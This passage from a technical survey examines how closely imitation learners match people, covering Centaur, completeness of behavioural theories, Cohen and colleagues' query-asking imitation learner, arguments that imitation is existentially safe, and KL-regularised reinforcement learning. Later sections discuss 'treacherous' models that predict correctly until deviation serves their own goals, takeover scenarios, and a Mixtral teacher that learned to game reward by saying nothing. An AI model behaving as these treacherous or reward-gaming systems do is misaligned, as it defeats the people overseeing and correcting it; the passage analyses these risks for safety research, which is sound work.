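in natural-logarithm units per token. At a typical 4.5 characters per token, the constant is about 0.54 bits per character. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt*, recovered much of the data from a graph in the original paper and fitted the same formula again. Their constant was 1.82, or about 0.58 bits per character.

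The divergence is the loss that remains after subtracting the constant, so a small difference between the two constants can change it considerably. For Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the original formula gives a divergence of 0.25 per token. The new formula, fitted to mostly the same data, gives 0.16, about a third less.

Both fits assume that the curve keeps its shape far beyond the largest model anyone trained, and that an infinitely large model of this type with unlimited data would match the writers exactly. We can't tell from a fitted constant whether the remaining loss comes from unpredictable writing or from a pattern that no model of the type can learn. If we gave a coin model more and more choices by the person who alternates, its loss would level off at 1 bit per choice, and we would mistake that for the person's entropy. Transformers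 can learn far more patterns than coin models, but each has a limited context window, and the results of Scheibner and colleagues suggest that a longer one would reduce the loss further.

The estimates therefore run from zero to 1.3 bits per character. A language model that loses 0.54 bits per character might imitate its writers almost perfectly, or nearly all of its loss might be divergence. On a page of 2,000 characters, the difference is over 1,000 bits.

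### Many writers and one person

Mahoney (2006), in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, argues that ideal text compression would be equivalent to passing the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. But even an ideal compressor, with zero divergence, would match only the population that wrote the corpus.

Suppose 60% of writers always spell "colour" with a u and the other 40% never do. The ideal predictor gives the u a probability of 60% when the word first appears, although no individual writer uses it 60% of the time. After that, it gives the same spelling a probability of 100%. A machine that samples from this predictor writes consistently like one randomly chosen member of the population, but nothing specifies which one.

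The population's distribution is a mixture of its writers, with each writer's share of the documents as the prior weight. The three-line bound therefore limits the ideal predictor's total divergence from any one writer to log₂(1/share) bits. For someone who wrote one document in 100 million, the limit is about 27 bits, however long the document is. Given enough of that person's writing, the ideal predictor would usually continue it much as they would. The bound gives no limit for a person who wrote nothing in the corpus.

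A real predictor diverges somewhat from the population, and the average doesn't show which documents account for the divergence. If a predictor lost 1,000 extra bits on every document by that one writer in 100 million, its average loss would rise by only about 0.00001 bits per document.

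## Models of people's choices in experiments

Psychologists and economists also rank models by how well they predict people, and their experiments allow two checks that are hard to make on English text. Researchers can run a model as if it were a participant and compare its choices with people's. If the same situation comes up often enough, they can also measure how far the best model in a class is from how people actually choose.

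### Centaur's lead over specialised models

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a language model trained to predict what participants in psychology experiments will do. Its training data, Psych-101, consists of 160 experiments rewritten as text, with the instructions and every choice in order. It covers about 60,000 participants and 10.7 million choices. The researchers started from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, and trained a small set of added parameters to minimise log loss on the participants' responses.

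The model was trained on data from 90% of the participants and tested on the rest. It was compared with the original Llama and 14 specialised models from cognitive science and statistics, such as models of learning from reward. Three further tests used experiments not in Psych-101. One replaced the spaceships in a familiar task with magic carpets, one added a third option to a two-option task, and one tested logical reasoning, which Psych-101 leaves out. The table gives the average log loss per response in natural-logarithm units.

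| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Third option added | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A loss of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave the participant's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised models. It beat them in all but one experiment. Part of this lead may come from how Binz and colleagues set up the comparison. Researchers usually fit specialised models to individuals, but here each specialised model used one set of parameters for all participants, while Centaur read each participant's session so far and could adjust to that person's habits.

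Binz and colleagues claim that Centaur can "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language", and suggest using it to try out experiments before recruiting people. Centaur is not a Bayesian mixture, and no theorem limits its regret. But getting from its score to this claim takes the same inference that people make from regret bounds, that a model that predicts people better than its rivals also behaves like a person. The score of 0.44 alone doesn't support that inference, because nobody knows how much of it is due to the participants' unpredictability.

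### Running Centaur as a participant

A simulated participant has to continue from its own choices, whereas a predictor always works from a participant's real history. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difference in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* using a model that repeats its last choice with a fixed probability.

Suppose a participant chooses between two slot machines 100 times. The first machine pays out 80% of the time and the second 20%, and the rates swap after 50 choices. The participant starts on the first machine and moves to the second at one of eight equally likely moments soon after the swap, so the session has an entropy of 3 bits. A model that repeats the last choice with probability 99% loses about 9 bits, while a model that gives each machine a 50% chance every time loses 100. But the first model's choices don't depend on rewards, so when it runs on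 its own, it finishes on the better machine only half the time. A model can therefore fail to learn from rewards even when its divergence from the participant is only about 6 bits, or 0.06 bits per choice.

Binz and colleagues recognised that running the model is a stronger test, and they reported favourable results from three simulations. The first used the horizon task, in which participants make four instructed choices between two slot machines and then either one or six free ones. Centaur's average reward was 54.1 and people's was 52.8, each with a standard deviation of 2.9 across runs. A statistical test supported the claim that the averages are within 3 points of each other, but that margin is about one standard deviation. Centaur was also about as likely as people to choose the less familiar machine in order to learn about it.

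The second simulation used a task that separates people who repeat whatever was rewarded from people who plan ahead. Centaur's runs included both types and blends of the two, as human runs do. In the third simulation, Centaur predicted the choices of either people or an artificial agent in economic games. Like the original participants, it predicted people's choices more accurately (64% correct) than the agent's (35%).

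Namazova and colleagues, who had advice from Binz on using the model, ran Centaur on three tasks with less favourable results. In the slot-machine task with the swap, Centaur had a lower log loss than Llama but switched only weakly to the better machine. In some runs it kept choosing the first machine to the end, and in others it seemed to choose at random. Llama switched more convincingly. The result shows that log loss and simulated behaviour can rank two models in opposite orders. It doesn't measure how closely Centaur matches people, because the sequences the models had to predict came from a standard learning model.

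The other two comparisons used human data. On the horizon task, Centaur predicted people about as well as a specialised model did. People explore more when they have six free choices, because they have longer to use what they learn, but Centaur's simulated choices did not show this effect. Its share of good choices also did not rise as much over the six trials as people's did. Binz and colleagues had reported success on the same task, but they compared total reward and a single measure of exploration, which could match even if the trial-by-trial pattern did not. *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026) reports that features of how other AI agents carry out a task reliably separate them from people even when they perform equally well.

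The third task was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Centaur's training data. Participants use feedback to work out whether to match cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning. Centaur made substantially more errors than people did, both by sticking with an old rule after negative feedback and by dropping a correct rule after positive feedback. A specialised model predicted and simulated people's choices better. It had the advantage of being fitted to other participants in the same test, but Centaur is claimed to work for any experiment that can be put into words. Namazova and colleagues show most of these differences in graphs without giving numerical values, so it is clearer that Centaur behaves differently from people than how large the differences are.

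### Changed instructions and simulated experiments

In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) put the instruction "Please choose option A" into multiple-choice questions like those used in training. A system that understood the instruction would always pick A. They conclude that Centaur has a fundamental limitation in understanding instructions. Ding told Live Science that a good test score can hide overfitting when training and test questions share the same shortcuts. Testing on held-out participants does little to reveal such overfitting, because they answered the same questions as the participants in the training data.

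*Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that Centaur lacks basic human limits and so behaves very implausibly after simple changes to an experiment. Science (2025) reported two of the critics' examples: Centaur recalls too many digits and responds faster than any person could. An imitator with these faults might do well on familiar tasks but act unlike a person when its circumstances change.

Much of the criticism is about whether Centaur explains how people think. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether matching people's behaviour indicates that the underlying mechanisms match. An imitator doesn't need to share those mechanisms. Namazova and colleagues make the same point about simulated participants, comparing them with AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold.

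Centaur may still be useful for simulating some experiments. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents developed theories of how people choose between pairs of options, using experiments that each had 25 participants simulated by Centaur. The theories were then tested on ten experiments with people, and the paper reports that such theories can generalise to humans. The test compared how often each option was chosen, which a model can get right even if the order of its choices is unlike a person's.

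### The share of predictable behaviour that a theory captures

To find a model's distance from people, researchers need to know how well anyone could predict them. Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan (2017), in *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?*, use this limit to define a theory's completeness:

completeness = (error of a naive guess − error of the theory) / (error of a naive guess − lowest achievable error)

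The theory's error is measured with its best-fitting parameters. A completeness of 0 means the theory does no better than the naive guess, and 1 means no predictor with the same information could do better. If the error is log loss, the lowest achievable error is the demonstrator's entropy, and 1 minus completeness equals the approximation gap divided by the naive guess's divergence. Kleinberg and colleagues use squared error instead. For a yes-or-no outcome, a predictor's squared error exceeds the lowest achievable error by the average squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities.

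A lookup table provides an estimate of the lowest achievable error. It records how often each choice followed each possible history. With enough data, these frequencies approach the true probabilities, so the estimate requires no theory of the behaviour.

### People trying to imitate a coin

In their main experiment, Kleinberg and colleagues asked people online to write sequences of eight heads or tails that looked like tosses of a fair coin. Most participants wrote 50 sequences, with 30 seconds for each, and were told they would be paid only if a computer could not confidently identify their sequences as human. After removing people who often repeated a sequence, the researchers had 21,975 sequences from 471 people.

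The task was to predict the eighth call from the first seven. Seven calls have 128 possible histories, so each history appeared in about 170 sequences on average. Kleinberg and colleagues tested two theories from behavioural economics. In the urn theory, people act as if they were drawing balls from an urn without putting them back, so each head makes another head less likely. In the fading-influence theory, every earlier call makes the opposite call more likely next, and older calls have less effect.

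| Predictor | Mean squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.2500 | 0% |
| Urn theory | 0.2494 | 10% |
| Fading-influence theory | 0.2492 | 13% |
| Decision tree with two splits | 0.2477 | 38% |
| Decision tree without that limit | 0.2443 | 93% |
| Lookup table | 0.2439 | 100% |

The decision trees used features that researchers already considered important, such as the number of heads, the lengths of runs and how often the calls alternated. Their success suggests that the theories rely on roughly the right features but combine them badly.

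The frequencies after three calls show one such mistake. In both theories, heads is more likely after three tails than after tails, heads, tails, because three tails create more pressure for a reversal. But the participants called heads 52% of the time after three tails and 60% of the time after tails, heads, tails, where heads continues the alternation. No choice of parameters lets either theory reproduce this order, so fitting the theories to more data would not correct the mistake.

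The remaining error is large compared with any regret. For probabilities near one half, the difference in squared error between the fading-influence theory and the lookup table corresponds to about 0.015 bits per prediction, or more than 300 bits over all the sequences. The theory has two parameters, so a Bayesian mixture over their values would have a regret of roughly 14 bits (log₂ 21,975).

The result does not seem specific to these sequences. The theories' completeness stayed at or below 20% when the lookup table from the main experiment was used to predict sequences with other symbols, longer sequences and sequences from another laboratory. With new tables for real decisions, the fading-influence theory was 17% to 21% complete for baseball umpires' calls and 6% to 11% complete for online games of rock-paper-scissors.

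A model with low completeness can still imitate people well, because completeness depends on how good the naive guess is. These participants were trying to behave like a fair coin, and they came close. When Kleinberg and colleagues used a lookup table to tell human sequences from real coin tosses, its squared error was 0.2422, compared with 0.25 for guessing. With an error that high, even an ideal judge would classify at most about 59% of single sequences correctly. A fair coin is therefore a reasonably good imitation of these people over eight calls, although a judge who saw many sequences from the same source could do much better.

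### What completeness leaves out

The lowest achievable error depends on what information the predictor has. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, studied 179 students who each put a price on the same 50 lotteries. Cumulative prospect theory, which allows people to misjudge probabilities and to treat losses differently from gains, was 95% complete. Its squared error was 67.4, compared with 65.6 for the lookup table. But when the researchers sorted people into three groups using their prices for five lotteries, the lookup table's error fell to 55.5 on a somewhat different test. When they fitted the theory to each group separately, its error also fell, to 57.1, which made it 96% complete. Much better predictions were therefore possible even though the theory was 95% complete in the original test, but they required information about who was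 answering.

Squared error also rewards predicting the average price rather than the range of prices people give. An imitator that always named the average price for each lottery could be 100% complete, even though the students' prices varied widely.

*Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) calls the original measure fitted completeness because it scores only a theory's best-fitting parameters. It proposes a probabilistic measure that accounts for how likely each parameter value is under the theory, so a theory that allows many badly fitting values scores lower. This measure is more relevant to an imitator that draws parameter values at random from the theory and follows them.

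### Why long histories defeat the lookup table

A lookup table needs many examples of each history. Fudenberg and colleagues tested how much this matters by rebuilding the coin-sequence table from smaller samples. With a tenth of the data, the table's squared error was 0.2592, worse than guessing. The error fell to 0.2504 with a fifth of the data and to 0.2441 with all of it.

Chance errors in the 128 estimated frequencies can explain this pattern. They should add to the table's error about 128 × 0.25 divided by the number of sequences used to build it. With all the data, that is about 0.0016. The lowest achievable error is therefore probably nearer 0.2425, which would make the fading-influence theory closer to 11% complete than 13%. Fudenberg and colleagues' estimate of the sampling error, below 0.0001, is too small to explain why the table does so much worse on smaller samples.

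The table for the eighth call is possible only because it pools data from hundreds of people. No participant wrote more than 50 sequences, too few to put even one in each of the 128 rows, so the study measures the distance to a population, not to any one person. As histories get longer, even pooling soon stops being enough. A table for the twentieth call would need 524,288 rows and, at 170 sequences per row, about 90 million sequences. In the slot-machine task, where each trial has two possible choices and two possible outcomes, a table for the hundredth choice would need about 4 × 10⁵⁹ rows, and outside the laboratory a person's full history almost never repeats.

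Researchers can group similar histories together, but they must then assume that the differences within each group don't matter. They can also replace the table with the best available machine-learning model, but its error may be well above the lowest achievable, which would make theories look more complete than they are. Kleinberg and colleagues tried several standard methods, including a form of linear regression that had an error of 0.2475. With that as the benchmark, the fading-influence theory would have looked 32% complete.

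Binz and colleagues faced the same difficulty with Centaur. They estimated the limit on prediction for only two experiments, because in most of Psych-101 each choice depends on earlier ones. Centaur did better than the estimated limit in both. This was possible because the estimate assumed that people answer each question independently, while Centaur could use their earlier answers. Without those answers, it did about as well as the specialised models and reached roughly half of the limit.

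## An imitation learner with a guarantee about harmful events

Even if researchers could show that an imitator's divergence from a person was small, the imitator could still do serious harm, because the divergence is an average over what the person does and hardly registers acts that the person never takes. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) addresses this problem with a learner that asks the person for help when its models disagree. The paper proves a limit on how likely the learner is to cause events that would be unlikely if the person acted alone.

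### How much harm a small divergence allows

Suppose an imitator Q has a total divergence of R bits from a person P over a whole run, and the person never causes some event B. Then

Q(B) ≤ 1 − 2⁻ᴿ.

The proof takes four steps.

1. By definition, −R is the average of log₂(Q(x)/P(x)) over the person's trajectories.
2. An average of logarithms is never larger than the logarithm of the average, so −R is at most log₂ of the average of Q(x)/P(x).
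3. Weighting each ratio by P(x) leaves the sum of Q(x) over the trajectories that the person might produce. None of them is in B, so the sum is at most 1 − Q(B).
4. Therefore 2⁻ᴿ ≤ 1 − Q(B), which rearranges to the result.

No better limit is possible. An imitator could wipe a company's records with probability one in a million at each step and otherwise behave exactly as the person would. Each step would add −log₂(1 − 1/1,000,000), or about 1.44 millionths of a bit, to the divergence. Over a million steps, the total would be 1.44 bits, and the imitator would wipe the records at least once with probability 63%, which is exactly the maximum the formula allows.

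| Total divergence R, in bits | Highest possible probability of B |
|---|---|
| 0.0145 | 1% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 1.44 | 63% |
| 10 | 99.9% |
| 30 | 99.9999999% |

Under realizability, the regret bound is 30 bits when the person's own distribution has a prior weight of about one in a billion, and at 30 bits the limit on harm is too weak to be useful in practice. With a prior weight of w, the limit is 1 − w, which is also the probability that an imitator sampling from the mixture follows a wrong model.

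Observing the person before imitating them replaces w with a posterior weight, which is usually much larger. But some wrong models may differ from the person only in situations that have not yet come up. Until one does, even long observation doesn't reduce these models' weight relative to the true model's.

### How the learner works

Earlier theory mostly assumed that the environment restarts, which Cohen and colleagues compare to a driver getting a new car after every crash. Their learner's environment never restarts. The learner starts with only its prior and learns while it acts. At each step it does the following.

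1. It updates a posterior over models of the person, using only the choices that the person made. Its own choices don't count as evidence.
2. It ranks the models by posterior weight and selects a top set. A model belongs to the set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it. The designer chooses α, and a smaller α lets more models in.
3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any top model gives, and takes the action with that probability.
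4. If the top models disagree, these lowest probabilities sum to less than 1. With the remaining probability, θ, the learner asks the person to choose the action.

Suppose the class contains the person's own distribution and the imitator that wipes records once in a million steps, with equal weights. A Bayesian mixture would have about a 32% chance of wiping the records within a million steps. The new learner gives that act the lower of its two probabilities, which is zero, and at each step it has a one-in-a-million chance of asking for help. It never wipes the records as long as the person's distribution stays in the top set.

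The general argument works the same way. As long as the true model is in the top set, the lowest probability for an action can't exceed the person's own. Asking adds θ times the person's probability, so

learner's probability of an action ≤ (1 + θ) · person's probability.

The learner can reach this limit. For example, a person might call heads with probability 2/3, while the top set contains the true model and a model that gives heads probability 1/3. The lowest probabilities in the set are then 1/3 for heads and 1/3 for tails, so the learner asks with the remaining probability of 1/3. The total probability of tails, including when the learner asks and the person calls tails, is 1/3 + 1/3 · 1/3 = 4/9, which is 4/3 of the person's 1/3.

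### The guarantees

Let w be the prior weight of the true model, A the number of available actions, t the number of steps, and

s = A · (24/w + 12) / α³.

Cohen and colleagues prove these results, among others:

- Theorem 1 limits the questions. The expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most s.
- Theorem 2 concerns the top set. The true model stays in it forever with probability at least 1 − α/w.
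- Theorem 4 limits a divergence. If the true model stays in the top set, then over t steps KL(learner ‖ person) ≤ (s·t²)^(1/3) / (1 − α/w)² − ln(1 − α/w), in natural-logarithm units.
- Theorem 5 limits harm. If the person would cause an event with probability p, let q be the probability that the learner causes it while the true model stays in the top set. Then q ≤ s·t² / [ln(s·t²/(27p)) − 3·ln ln(1 + (s·t²/p)^(1/3)/3)]³.

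The last two results also require the environment and the person to respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it.

Theorem 1 allows the learner to ask infinitely many questions, but ever more rarely. If θ were 1/√t at step t, the sum of the cubes would be about 2.6 even though the questions would never end. θ is cubed because the learner finds the models' errors through the person's answers, which it gets only with probability θ. This adds one more factor of θ to a standard kind of bound on squared errors.

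The proof of Theorem 2 tracks the reciprocal of the true model's posterior weight. This number starts at 1/w and may rise or fall each time the person answers a question, but on average it doesn't rise. Because it is also never negative, the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α/w.

The result is much simpler than Theorem 5 when the person would never cause the event. Multiplying zero by 1 + θ still gives zero, so the learner can cause the event only after the true model has dropped out of the top set, which happens with probability at most α/w. If w is about one in a thousand and α is a hundredth of w, this limit is 1%, compared with 99.9% for a Bayesian mixture with the same prior.

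### Reversing the divergence

The divergence in Theorem 4 averages over what the learner does instead of what the person does. This reversed divergence is infinite if the learner has any chance of taking an action that the person never takes. For example, it is infinite for the imitator that wipes records once in a million steps, although the divergence in the usual direction is only 1.44 bits.

A finite value also limits acts that are merely rare for the person. Grouping all trajectories into those that contain the event and those that do not gives

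q ≤ (R + 1) / log₂(1/p),

where R is the reversed divergence in bits and p and q are the two probabilities of the event. The improvement is slow, because p enters only through its logarithm. If R is 10 bits and the person causes the event once in a million runs, the learner might still cause it in 55% of runs. A limit of 1% requires p to be about 10⁻³³¹.

### How rare an event must be before Theorem 5 applies

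Take two actions, w = 2⁻¹⁰ and α = w/100. Then 1/α is 102,400 and s is about 5.3 × 10¹⁹. Theorem 5 is informative only if its limit on q is below 1, and from an inequality in its proof this happens when

p < exp(−(s·t²)^(1/3)).

For a single step, the exponent is about −3.75 million, so p must be below roughly 10 to the power −1,630,000. For a limit of 1%, p must be below about 10 to the power −7,560,000.

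The factor 1 + θ gives a far tighter bound here. It is at most 2, so the learner can at most double the person's probability in one step, and over t steps q ≤ 2ᵗ·p. With these settings, Theorem 5 improves on this doubling bound only after more than 10²⁰ steps. Theorem 4 has a similar problem, since the doubling argument already limits the reversed divergence to about 1 bit per step.

The formula is weak partly because Theorem 1 limits only the average number of questions the learner asks. An unlikely event might occur mainly on runs where the learner asks far more questions than usual, and the event's probability could grow at many steps of those runs. Cohen and colleagues say they don't know whether the dependence on α can be improved.

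### The travel agency experiment

In a small simulation, the learner does much better than its guarantees require. Cohen and colleagues simulate an employee at a travel agency who recommends restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation specifies four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. For each client and feature, the employee says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1. This gives 3¹², or 531,441, possible models of the employee, one of which is correct.

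A client quits if the recommendations so far are more than 100 times as likely under some other set of probabilities as under the right one. A client who always wants a restaurant with a Michelin star therefore quits the first time a recommended restaurant doesn't have a star.

With α = 10⁻¹⁴, the learner queried the employee an average of about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. A client needs a recommendation on about three steps in eight, so the employee handled about 4% of the requests. Assuming a uniform prior, the limit in Theorem 1 for this problem is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The simulation is evidence that the guarantees are very loose, but it is not evidence about people whom no model in the class describes.

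### What realizability contributes

Every theorem above assumes realizability (the paper's Assumption 1). Cohen and colleagues call this one of the main weaknesses of their results and write that "in many contexts, the realizability assumption is infeasible". They leave approximate versions of the assumption to later work.

The other weakness they name is the choice of α, which has to be well below w. Nobody knows w for a real person, and they offer no general method for estimating it. Reducing the first weakness can make this one worse. A designer can make realizability more plausible by including every program that runs in linear time, with a prior weight that halves for each extra bit of length. But if the shortest accurate program for the person has 1,000 bits, w is around 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. With α proportional to w, the limit in Theorem 1 grows as the fourth power of 1/w.

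Cohen and colleagues suggest starting with a long period in which the person makes every choice. Whenever half of the models confidently predict the wrong choice, the true model's weight nearly doubles, so it can rise quickly. In the worst case, each choice rules out only one model, and the true model's weight hardly rises.

### The learner and the fair-coin person

The two biased-coin models show what can happen without realizability. One gives heads a probability of 1/3 and the other 2/3, and they have equal prior weights. Suppose the person calls heads half the time and α is 0.01.

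If the person's answers so far contain d more of one side than of the other, the less favoured model has a posterior weight of 1/(1 + 2ᵈ). With two models, the less favoured one stays in the top set as long as this weight is at least 0.01. The weight is 1/65, or about 0.015, at d = 6 and 1/129, or about 0.008, at d = 7, so the learner drops that model when d reaches 7.

Until then, the lowest probabilities are 1/3 for heads and 1/3 for tails, so the learner asks the person a third of the time. Each answer moves the lead up or down by one with equal probability, so reaching a lead of 7 in either direction takes 7² = 49 questions on average, spread over about 147 calls.

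During this period the imitation is perfect. Each call is heads with probability 1/3 + 1/3 · 1/2 = 1/2, whatever came before. Once only one model remains, its probabilities sum to 1, so the learner never asks again. Without new answers the posterior can't change, so the learner calls heads either two thirds or one third of the time forever, depending on which model remains. The ordinary mixture keeps receiving new data, so it at least switches between the two wrong models.

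Suppose it would be harmful for either side to come up more than 600 times in 1,000 calls. The person would cause this in about one in five billion runs, but the learner would cause it in more than 90% of runs.

A smaller α only delays the problem. With α = 10⁻⁶ the learner stops at a lead of 20, after 400 questions on average, and with α = 10⁻¹⁴ it stops at a lead of 47, after 2,209. By contrast, if the person does call heads with probability 2/3, the learner with α = 0.01 asks about 21 questions and settles on the right model 99.2% of the time, where Theorem 2 guarantees at least 98%.

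Cohen and colleagues think it plausible that if the closest model in the class rarely causes a bad event, the learner will rarely cause it too. The coins are a counterexample for α = 0.01. If the person calls heads 49% of the time, the tails-leaning model is the closest, and both it and the person almost never produce more than 600 heads in 1,000 calls. But the learner settles on the heads-leaning model 43% of the time, and it produces more than 600 heads in about 40% of runs. With α = 10⁻¹⁴, it settles on the wrong model only 13% of the time, so the conjecture may hold if α is small enough.

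### The argument that imitation is existentially safe

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter make a broader argument that does not use these theorems. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and then caused or allowed extinction would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human. Advanced imitation learners will probably imitate humans well, so they will probably not do this. Cohen and Hutter add that training pushes the system towards behaviour indistinguishable from a human's, so anyone who predicts catastrophe should justify every step of their argument.

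Much of the paper answers six arguments for the opposite conclusion. David Krueger suggested that "achieve this goal optimally" may be a simpler description of some human actions than "achieve it as a human would", so a learner might adopt it. Cohen and Hutter reply that the learner has to explain all of its data. A model that copies humans in most situations and plans optimally in a few is more complicated than one that always copies them. They also point out that no human has acted optimally in the sense of taking over the world to ensure success.

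Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a system able to simulate human planning must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter accept this but distinguish producing a plan from carrying it out. A subroutine can work out which emails a person would send without sending them. Yudkowsky also argued that accurate prediction needs a goal-directed component to allocate attention, and that this component might seize resources to predict better. Cohen and Hutter reply that the component's past choices would have affected only the computation it belongs to, so a model of its actions that ignored the outside world would be simpler and work just as well.

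Paul Christiano's argument involves hypothetical intelligent beings who broadcast accurate predictions and then insert a well-timed error to influence our world. Cohen and Hutter think an explanation of the data that includes these beings is too complicated to get much weight, because a simpler one could use the same list of possible worlds without them. They also dismiss a scenario, based on a story by Gwern Branwen, where an imitator continues a tale about a superintelligence. They reason that a human author couldn't write a takeover plan that works in reality, so an accurate imitation of that author wouldn't either.

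Cohen and Hutter respond at greatest length to an argument by Evan Hubinger and colleagues about systems that behave well during training in order to pursue other goals later. They argue that the part of a network with those goals would contribute nothing to its predictions beyond approving the output of the part that imitates, so training would tend to gradually remove it or replace it with something simpler. They concede that this argument is not conclusive and depends on the network's design.

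### What evidence would support the premise

These replies make some routes to catastrophe less plausible, but the main argument depends on the premise that advanced imitators imitate well. The imitator that wipes records once in a million steps imitates very well when judged by log loss. Training penalises the fault by only 1.44 millionths of a bit per step, and it doesn't penalise a fault confined to situations outside the training data. The fault would also be hard to notice in advance, since there is a 99% chance that it doesn't appear in the first 10,000 steps.

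A low measured log loss can't establish the premise. The first formula in this section bounds the probability of an unprecedented act below 1% only if the total divergence is below 0.0145 bits, but estimates of the entropy of English are uncertain by over 1,000 bits for a single page.

Running the imitator gives more direct evidence. If no catastrophe occurs in n complete, independent runs, testers can be 95% confident that its probability per run is below about 3/n. A limit of 1% would take about 300 such runs, and a limit of one in a million would take about three million. The runs would have to resemble real use, including its rare situations, and testers would have to ensure that a failure during testing did no damage. Centaur gives some reason for caution, because its accuracy at predicting people did not always carry over to simulations.

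The conclusion could still be true even if the imitation is inaccurate. An imitator that calls heads too often is inaccurate but harmless, and most errors in copying people would be clumsy rather than catastrophic. To cause extinction, the errors would have to add up to a competent plan that no person has ever carried out. That makes an accidental takeover unlikely, but this argument doesn't rely on accurate imitation, so it needs its own evidence about what training produces.

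### Objections to the learner

The learner would matter if arguments like Cohen and Hutter's fail. Cohen presented it in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021), a post on a forum for AI safety researchers. The inner alignment problem is the worry that training may select a model with goals of its own. Such a "treacherous" model would predict the person correctly until an error served its goals. In the discussion, Cohen said that he expects the simplest accurate model to be honest, and that he works on the problem in case he is wrong.

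Christiano mainly objected to the number of questions. If there are many treacherous models and each departs from the person at a different moment, each question rules out only one of them, so the number of questions can grow in proportion to 1/w. Christiano thought w was probably below 2 to the power −10¹⁴ for a real person. Cohen agreed that the learner could do no better in such a case and that the limit he had proved was worse. He argued that the case was unrealistic because ordinary data would quickly eliminate most wrong models. The number of questions would then depend on the weight of the treacherous models relative to that of the true model.

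Christiano and Cohen disagreed about that ratio. Christiano said it wouldn't be surprising if the true model took 100 bits more to describe than a treacherous one, which would make the ratio about 2¹⁰⁰ and the method unworkable. Cohen expected the true model to be shorter, since a treacherous model has to compute what the person would do and also decide when to deviate. Christiano replied that part of a program is not always simpler than the whole. A short program can generate a long one and then run it, and a model of a person might be compressible in this way.

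Vanessa Kosoy sketched a different rule for a setting with two actions and deterministic models. Let ε be an upper limit on the total prior weight of treacherous models and δ a lower limit on the weight of the true one. The learner adds up the prior weight of the surviving models that predict each action. It acts only if one total exceeds the other by more than ε, or if no surviving model predicts the other action. Otherwise it asks the human. Treacherous models can't change the decision when the margin is larger than ε. The number of questions is roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ. Christiano accepted the result for this simplified setting, but he thought there was a significant probability that ε/δ is 2¹⁰⁰ or more.

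Hubinger objected that Cohen had assumed the problem away by treating the trained model as a perfect Bayesian reasoner. Rohin Shah answered that Bayesian updating plays the role of the training process, and that the models it selects among can have their own goals. Hubinger withdrew the objection but still thought most of the danger came from the ways real training differs from Bayesian updating. Kosoy proposed training several networks from different random starting points as a substitute for the top set. Hubinger pointed to evidence that networks trained the same way behave very similarly. If they all shared an error, taking the lowest of their probabilities wouldn't remove it.

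On realizability, the post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* argues that the imitator can be larger than the person it models, so it avoids the usual difficulty of a reasoner that must model a world containing itself. The extra size makes room for an accurate model, but someone still has to include that model in the class and give it enough prior weight. When Christiano asked how much data would bring the divergence close to zero, Cohen replied that no amount of data would bring his bound there.

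### Training an imitator to earn reward

Developers often take an imitator and train it further by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system to earn more reward. To prevent extreme behaviour, they penalise or limit KL(new policy ‖ imitator), where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. They hope that if the new policy stays close to the imitator, and the imitator is close to the person, the new policy will be close to the person too. Ordinary distances have this property, called the triangle inequality.

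*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows with a one-step example that a new policy can be close to an imitator in KL divergence, and the imitator close to the person, without the policy being close to the person. In the example, the person never takes some act, while the imitator and the new policy both take it with probability ε/2, for any positive ε up to 1. KL(policy ‖ imitator) is then zero and KL(person ‖ imitator) is less than ε, but KL(policy ‖ person) is infinite.

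Reinforcement learning can also make a rare act common. Suppose the imitator that wipes records once in a million steps gets further training that rewards wiping them. The resulting policy might behave as the imitator does in million-step runs where it wipes the records at least once. The imitator has a 63% chance of such a run, so the policy's divergence from it is only log₂(1/0.63), or about 0.66 bits. A limit of 1 bit on the divergence would therefore allow a policy that is certain to wipe the records.

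Cohen and colleagues prove a more general result for a Bayesian imitator whose class contains all computable models. For each model, there is another that makes the same predictions until some new kind of event occurs, and then predicts actions that earn high reward. If describing the event and the switch takes Δ extra bits, the second model has at least 2^−Δ times the prior weight of the first. Both models fit all data from before the event equally well. A policy that waits for the event and then seeks reward therefore has a divergence of at most about Δ bits from the imitator, even if the person would never behave that way. More training data helps very little, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

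They tested part of this reasoning with Mixtral, an open language model. The model played a teacher and a student in short conversations, and the teacher earned reward when a second program rated the student's replies as positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. When the total divergence from the original model was limited to 20 natural-logarithm units, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student then gave empty replies. A teacher trained with a limit of 10 shifted partly toward the same behavior. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the original teacher in about 89% of comparisons with the first trained teacher and 85% with the second.

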